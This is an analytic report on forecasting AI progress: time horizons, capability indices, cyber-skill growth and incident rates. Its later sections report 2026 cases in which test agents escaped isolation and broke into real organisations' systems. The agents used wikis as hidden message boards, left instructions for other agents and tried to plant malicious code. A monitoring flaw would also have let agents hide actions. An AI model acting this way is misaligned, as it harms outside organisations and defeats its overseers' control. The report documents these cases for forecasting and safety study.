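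The two-part model's forecasts stay close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Starting from GPT-5, the seven-month trend predicts 6.8 hours for February, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 was probably well above both forecasts. The forecasts differ most clearly after July, because in the two-part model reasoning reaches half its final level in June 2026 and its contribution can at most double after that. Base capability has already passed its own inflection point by then. The model therefore allows only a little more than one further doubling unless a breakthrough occurs.

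METR's November finding that growth was still exponential is evidence against such an early plateau, at least for tasks that a program can check. A few months of growth after June cannot rule out the plateau, because one last doubling would fit both models. The dispute is mainly about whether developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, and fitting a curve to past horizons cannot settle that.

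### Growth by domain

METR's main trend covers a narrow range of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Some have only an overall published score for each model. For these, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon at which the logistic curve would produce that score, given the estimated task lengths.

Horizons in software, science questions and mathematics contests were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On one set of contest problems, the horizon doubled about every three months, a rate of 16-fold a year. METR used a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose horizon took around 20 months to double, a rate of 1.5-fold a year.

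Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at a similar pace. Such a gap amounts to a delay of about 23 months if the horizon is 50 times shorter and doubles every four months. METR mentions inaccurate mouse clicks as one possible cause, because they accounted for 75% of the failures examined for one computer-use benchmark. If so, better tools could suddenly close part of the gap. The gap between mathematics and driving, in contrast, widens for as long as both trends continue.

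These estimates are rough. METR assumed how long each contest question takes instead of timing people, and it warns that trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths. Benchmarks also tend to contain tasks that are easy to score and therefore easy to train on, and their creators may choose subjects in which they expect rapid progress. Both tendencies would make AI progress across the economy look faster than it is.

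For incidents, the fastest-growing kind of harm eventually makes up most of the total. Automating a job that requires several skills can instead depend on the skill AI acquires last. METR therefore argues that when AI could automate its own research depends on the last skills to be automated, so an average horizon across domains could be a poor guide to that date.

### Measurements from real research

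OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. The horizons in the table are rough figures, calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints used for the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
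| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly grows. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two ranges. Even so, the success rates show why the two horizons can diverge, since task length became a weaker predictor of success. In March, the odds of success on the shorter tasks were 2.0 times the odds on the longer ones. By October they were only 1.6 times the odds, which lowers β from about 0.7 to 0.5.

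Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Someone planning to automate one of these jobs would learn more from its success rate than from a horizon averaged over all of them. These rates don't show where agents are improving fastest, because they don't measure change over time.

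In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. After adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. METR's chart shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times the OpenAI figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

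Part of the gap in levels may come from the units. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may complete METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so four hours on METR's scale could be as little as 24 minutes of such an expert's work. But OpenAI's October figures include newer models than Mythos Preview, so the gap between models of the same date is probably larger than 15-fold.

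The difference in growth is harder to explain by units, because a constant conversion factor would not affect a doubling time. A change in the mix of tasks could affect it. If researchers give better agents less clearly defined work, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents improve, even among tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving each model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what researchers do.

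METR's November update includes some of this less clearly defined work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is much easier to use when a program can check the answer.

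So far, these results show only that judgment lags behind coding. Judgment may be improving just as quickly from a lower starting point, as computer use was in 2025, or more slowly, as driving was. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts for automated research, and METR can tell which is right only by giving the same judgment tasks to later models.

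## Testing whether general AI progress sped up in 2024

METR's doubling times are shorter in more recent windows, but its tasks cover a narrow range of work and the recent windows contain few models. The research institute Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

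### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a long trend. Old models score near zero on a hard test and new models score near 100% on an easy one, so neither test reveals how far apart they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

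score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark through other models that were scored on several. For example, it can compare a weak model scored only on an easy benchmark with a strong model scored only on a hard one if GPT-4 was scored on both.

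The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling them while halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The calculation does not use release dates, so the method does not build in a trend.

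A single number for each model doesn't show which kinds of task the model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

### A line with one bend

Epoch's test uses only the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits a segmented regression, which is a line that can change slope at one date. The hackathon forecast of AI incidents used the same kind of line but fixed the change at 2021, whereas Epoch tries 5,000 dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared errors. The best date is 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase by a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The same procedure applied to METR's time horizons finds a break in October 2024, with 40% faster growth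 afterwards.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the better fit proves nothing by itself. Epoch therefore compares the two with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. A lower BIC is better. With 17 observations, each additional parameter raises the BIC by ln(17), or 2.8 points. The bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, which raise the BIC by 5.7 points. The better fit lowers it by 9.2 points, so the BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who gave both models even odds beforehand should now favour the bend by almost six to one.

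That is moderate evidence, and it depends on how heavily BIC penalizes the search for a date. Choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives the bent line more freedom than an ordinary parameter does. If the date counted as two parameters, the bent line's advantage would shrink to less than one point, and if it counted as three, the straight line would have the lower BIC. Epoch also resampled the 17 models 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. That figure is probably too high, because each sample contains only about 11 different models and the formula counts the repeats as new evidence.

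Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test a related method, which classifies progress as accelerating when the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. When they simulated steady progress, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if it detected every real doubling, a positive result would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only about 72%. On the real data, they found a break in the same month as Epoch did, but the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below their threshold.

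The slope before the break is the weakest part of the estimate. Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and their scores don't lie close to a line. The record rose by 14.6 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7.2 points over the next year with GPT-4, and by only 0.8 points in the year after that. The figure of 8 points a year averages the fast early gains with the later slowdown. Epoch says its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023, but removing them leaves GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as the only real frontier models before the break. Much of the apparent acceleration depends on whether the slow year after GPT-4 was the normal pace or a pause.

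### Eight curves and four measures

A single bend is only one way for progress to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, where y is the measure of capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group of models |
| Piecewise line | One bend, if the BIC favours it | Changes once |
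| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch applied these curves to four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared the curves by how well they forecast later models. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, forecast the later ones, then added one model to the data and repeated the forecast. The main criterion was the typical error over the following six months.

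Gaps between releases complicate the comparison. After GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new record on the index for almost a year, and then four did within four months. If each model counts once, busy periods dominate. If the record counts once a day and stays flat between releases, a change in release frequency can look like a change in the pace of progress. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

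- only models that set a record
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the record on each day, held flat between releases
- the record on each day, with straight lines drawn between releases

Its general conclusions were the same each time. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the reasoning split forecast them best. Some of the curves with a rising pace also did well on each of these three, so the data can't determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use external tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

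Epoch drew up its list of curves after reasoning models had changed the field. The reasoning split fits the period well, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to try it.

### Two groups of models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after Epoch's break and even after 19 August, the end of the 90% interval for the break's date. Epoch's method may explain the mismatch, because its two line segments must meet. If scores jump in September, the fitted line has to start climbing before then.

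A later analysis by Epoch AI, using scores from 1 September 2026, fits separate trends to the two groups. Record-setting reasoning models advance by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. On this account, neither group accelerated. The overall record sped up because the faster group began setting it, much as harm B came to dominate the total in the example of two harms.

When o1-mini appeared, the reasoning trend line started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Together, the two lines imply a rise of 25.1 points between April 2024 and December 2025, or 15 a year. Of this, 10.7 points would have come from continued progress at the non-reasoning pace, 4.7 from the initial jump and 9.7 from the reasoning line's steeper slope. The jump therefore accounts for about a third of the progress beyond the non-reasoning pace.

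This change of mix can't be the whole explanation, because non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, but by 11.1 points over the following year. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If its true value were 122, close to the score of its June 2023 version, the first year's gain would be about 4.5 points, still less than half the second year's. The division between the two groups is also imprecise. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and notes that developers increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions at around the same time, so the label "reasoning" covers all of these changes.

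### Objections to the acceleration

The three measures that accelerated are not independent. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to score and to train on. Both the capabilities index and the mathematics index include FrontierMath, and the same leading models set many of the records on all three measures. One change in training methods could therefore produce all three results without a similar improvement in other skills. A particular skill can also improve faster than the capabilities index, as cyber capability did in 2026.

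Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows how narrow the public evidence can be. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so a forecast that links computing power to task length rests on seven points. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from METR. Costa converts this concentration into an effective number of sources:

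effective sources = 1 / (sum of each source's squared share)

METR's share is 73%, and the calculation gives 1.85, although the results come from at least 16 sources. Dozens of METR results therefore don't count as dozens of independent confirmations. Costa chose the systems partly for an attempted analysis of compute and capability, so these figures describe that sample rather than all AI testing, and they are not a direct test of Epoch's index.

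Costa also compares seven models on METR's original and revised tasks and finds that a doubling of the horizon on the original tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the revised ones. Epoch found the 40% acceleration on the original tasks but compared eight curves using the revised ones, so the two results don't measure the same trend.

Another objection is that the index has no natural scale. Nobody can say whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 140 to 150, and stretching the upper part of the scale would create an acceleration. The formula partly answers this objection. If it is right, each additional point on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer on any given benchmark by the same factor, so a point has a consistent meaning. Ho and colleagues also convert capabilities into time horizons. The slopes before and after their break then correspond to doubling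 times of about 195 and 100 days, close to METR's 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024 on the original tasks. The figures agree partly because the conversion was fitted to METR's horizons. The size of the acceleration also depends on the measure. Epoch's own test gives an acceleration of 85% for the index and 40% for METR's series.

The gain from reinforcement learning could also be temporary. Once developers have made the easy improvements, progress might return to 6 or 8 points a year. The two-part model of time horizons by Ge and colleagues similarly allows the contribution of reasoning to level off.

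### Whether 2026 continued the line

Epoch's 14 points a year already include models from 2026, so that figure can't serve as a test of whether the trend continued. A line through only the nine record-setting reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year and gives these forecasts:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 156.2 |
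| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 157.2 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.0 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 160.7 | 162.5 |

The faster pace continued. Three of the four models scored above the forecast line, although all four were within its 95% prediction interval. At the pace before 2024, the record would have reached only about 159 by June. The gain from reasoning had therefore lasted almost two years, which makes a brief one-off boost unlikely but is weak evidence about when the gain will end. The scores show no clear second acceleration in public models by June.

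### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, computing power figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. In a report dated 5 November, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate very uncertain and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline period begins close to Epoch's break, so this speedup would come on top of the acceleration in 2024.

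Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main measurement, and it is quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

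Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best public model gained 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and 22.4 points a year from then until June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. The best model from any other company gained 15.0 and then 16.9 points a year in the same periods, 1.1 times as fast. Anthropic had fallen behind its competitors by September 2025 and then caught up, so its earlier pace is a low baseline. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that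 are easy to check.

The result from public models also depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the comparison ends in May, before its release, Anthropic's later pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that public models alone could show a single jump with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

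Outsiders can't check that argument properly, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says the exact amount is hard to know. METR disagreed with Anthropic's public risk report from August, finding that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

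METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion. Extending the public trend adds about 14 points to the index in a year, whereas an industry-wide acceleration as large as METR's estimate for Anthropic would add about 27.

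## Cyber capability and the agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI's ability to break into computer systems improved faster than the general index. That year, AI agents also broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. Forecasters therefore had to estimate the rate of a new kind of incident from a handful of cases, many of which became public only months later.

### A faster doubling time for cyber tasks

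The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do in cyberattacks. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest. Like METR, it then calculates a time horizon, here for 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

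In November 2025, the institute estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026. The difference adds up quickly:

growth factor = 2^(months / doubling time)

The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one, so 16 minutes would become 45 or 94 minutes. Over two years, the factors are 8 and 34.

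Progress between November and February probably can't explain the whole revision. The February estimate starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, but the post gives no starting date for the November estimate. If both covered the same period, the horizon would have had to grow three- to fourfold in three months to shorten the average doubling time so much. If the November estimate also covered earlier, slower years, that would explain part of the difference. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate still gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold.

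Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. The margin is hard to measure because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. AISI gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Newer models also gain the most from larger budgets, so the fixed limit probably makes progress look slower than it is for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

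AISI also runs longer tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "The Last Ones" as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and "Cooling Tower" as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time if they were equally good. The ranges have no active defenders, and each attack starts after the intruder has got in, so a model's success rate there is weak evidence of its chances against a well-defended company.

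Epoch's general index moved much less. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro was only about two and a half months ahead of the forecast line. A forecaster who assumed that cyber skills would track the index would have underestimated those skills in both new models.

AISI cautions that the two results may be an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Two models from the same spring aren't enough to tell which, because both would be above the trend line after either a single jump followed by growth at the old pace or a shift to faster growth. Telling these apart requires later models, and measuring those requires longer tasks than AISI had in May.

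### The break-ins and when they became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

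Two days after that announcement, Anthropic started to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, as early as April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left a connection open.

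Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes similar cases at Google and Meta. In a Google test in May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems and made changes there. Irregular also worked on both tests, so the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta may partly share a cause. A forecaster who treats them as three independent events will be too confident in the resulting rate.

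AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, they tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI and another testing firm disclosed their findings on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular had told OpenAI about a further incident with its models on 29 July.

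The number of known incidents involving OpenAI's agents kept growing. On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported another victim. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents first edited the wiki on 24 May and stopped on 22 June. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described more sites that outside researchers had found, including a chemistry wiki with close to 30 edits between May and July. An OpenAI agent had also accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, in June according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) says that no patient records were found among them.

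By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had edited Wikipedia articles without permission, and that millions of their queries may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). The edits were never visible to readers. Sözcü reports that agents also placed 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside sites, though OpenAI did not say when.

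| Developer | Affected systems | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google | Three companies | May | Probably after 26 August | About 3 months or more |
| OpenAI | Wikimedia (possible link to outage) | May | October | About 5 months |
| OpenAI | German wiki | 24 May – 22 June | By 7 September | 11 to 15 weeks |
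| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | June | September | 2 to 4 months |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | 3 to 10 days |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Targets of agents in AISI's test | 25–28 July | 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
| Meta | One company | No date given | August | Unknown |

(The date for Google is an inference. An Axios article of 26 August mentions similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta but none by Google.)

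Forecasters should count attacks by criminals separately from these test incidents. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign in September in which attackers used AI to compromise at least 395 organisations in 48 countries through flaws in print-management software. This one campaign would make up most of a combined total, even though better isolation of test environments would not have prevented it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, and that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. These attacks don't belong in the table either, unless a developer's test turns out to have caused them.

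### A rate estimated in mid-2026

None of the cases in the table was public on 1 July 2026, so a forecaster counting them that day would have found zero for the first half of the year. By October, it was clear that agents had entered the systems of at least five organisations in those six months: Google's three companies, at least one of Anthropic's three organisations, and the Medicare portal. The wikis and an unknown share of the organisations that OpenAI notified add to that count.

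A month later, the forecaster could have read a burst of disclosures as a jump in break-ins. The break-ins involving Hugging Face, the second hacked account and Anthropic's three organisations all became public in the second half of July. A count by disclosure date jumps from zero to five in a month, but the events go back to April, and the data can't show whether July was worse than May.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, is dated 1 September, but the cases it covers happened between April and July. A monthly count by entry date would therefore put all of them in the wrong month.

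The usual correction divides the number of known cases by the share that normally becomes public within the time elapsed. For example, if half of all cases take more than three months to surface, the count for the latest three months should roughly double. This wouldn't have helped on 1 July, because the known count was zero and dividing zero by any share gives zero. The correction also assumes that delays follow a stable pattern, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search months of old records, and a backlog surfaced within days.

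The tendency to report incidents also changed. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided not to stop the test. The public learned of both warnings on 26 August from a technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. SiliconANGLE quotes a post on X in which OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour largely as a research question, to be covered in research publications. Sözcü reports that in mid-September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even before it had settled how serious they were. An increase in disclosed cases between spring and autumn would therefore partly reflect the new policy.

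Victims rarely detect these break-ins themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not. In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. None of the victims had detected the access, and the agency learned of it from the developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. The count of such incidents therefore depends largely on how thoroughly developers search their own logs.

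### The rule of three

Seeing no events does not mean that the rate is zero, and a simple rule gives an upper limit. If each trial has a probability p of an event, the probability of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 1,000 trials without an event, the upper bound is about 0.3%. For events counted over time, the equivalent bound is 3 events per period observed.

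The rule holds only if the rate is constant, future trials resemble past ones, and every event would have come to light. A forecaster who applied it on 1 July to the first half of 2026 would have concluded that the rate of break-ins by developers' agents was at most three per half-year, when at least five organisations had already been affected.

AISI had given earlier models internet access in its tests and judged the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Suppose it had completed 1,000 runs with earlier models and seen no unsanctioned action. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such actions, but that bound would have applied only to those models. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

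A gradual change weakens the rule too. If the probability per run grew as fast as AISI's cyber horizon, by a factor of 5.9 a year, a year without events in n runs would allow a rate of up to about 18/n the next year, instead of 3/n. There is no evidence that break-ins track capability this closely. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, and the newest of the three stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents. But OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a single training run, so the rate of such behaviour was not constant even for one model.

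### How test conditions change the rate

AISI ran the same kind of cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic found far fewer problems in its own records.

| Test | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound 6.8%) |
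| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The overall rate in AISI's test is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. A forecaster who used either rate as the base rate for "AI agents under test" could be too high or too low by three orders of magnitude.

Much of the difference comes from how the tests worked. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic reviewed every run in which Claude could have obtained it, and most of those agents may never have come close to getting online. AISI counts actions that failed, such as the rejected code, whereas Anthropic's six runs all ended in unauthorised access. Anthropic's review also covers more models and many more kinds of task. Both organisations switched off safeguards that ordinary users' models have. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models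 did, but it offers no test of this claim. If the claim is true, both rates are too high for ordinary use.

Task difficulty seems to have a large effect on the incident rate. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Before the Hugging Face incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test involved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An evaluator could therefore cut the incident rate sharply by removing the impossible tasks, without changing the model.

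The 8% figure is also uncertain. If the 122 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. The true interval is wider because some of the ten runs influenced others. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and one agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

The five other models had no incidents in 44 runs. An exact calculation puts the upper bound on their combined incident rate at 6.6%, close to the 6.8% given by the rule of three. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate would have had no incidents in 44 runs 28% of the time, so the result doesn't show that these models are safer than Sol. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and the upper bound for any one of them is close to 30%, so one risky model among the five could easily have gone unnoticed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour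 is in other contexts.

### What outsiders don't know about exposure

To turn the number of break-ins into a rate, forecasters would need to know how many agent runs each company carried out, how many of those could reach the internet, how long they lasted, and what share of the runs the company has since checked. Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs is one of the few such figures published. It covers cybersecurity evaluations but not training, where agents at OpenAI first learned to get around their restrictions.

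OpenAI has sent more than 100 notices to organisations its models may have affected. These range from break-ins to unwanted edits, because the company notifies organisations if its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise affected a website. Nobody outside OpenAI can turn this count into a rate, because the number of runs isn't public. One hundred affected organisations would amount to one for every 100,000 runs if OpenAI had carried out ten million, and one for every ten million if it had carried out a billion.

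Outside reviews have not supplied the missing number. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine the Hugging Face incident, but it set the terms and limited the scope to roughly the week of the breach, according to Fortune. CERT-In's advisory names neither the developers nor the victims, and according to Eurasia Review, the advisory doesn't give the number of exposed records. The companies' own logs may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood later found a weakness at OpenAI that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitoring, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem.

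Agents' exposure to the internet has also changed since the summer. After a second pause, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October without internet access. If break-ins then become rarer, the cause could be better-behaved agents or fewer open connections. The difference matters for forecasts because an agent's clean record while offline doesn't predict how it will behave once a company reconnects it.

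## How expert panels' forecasts fared

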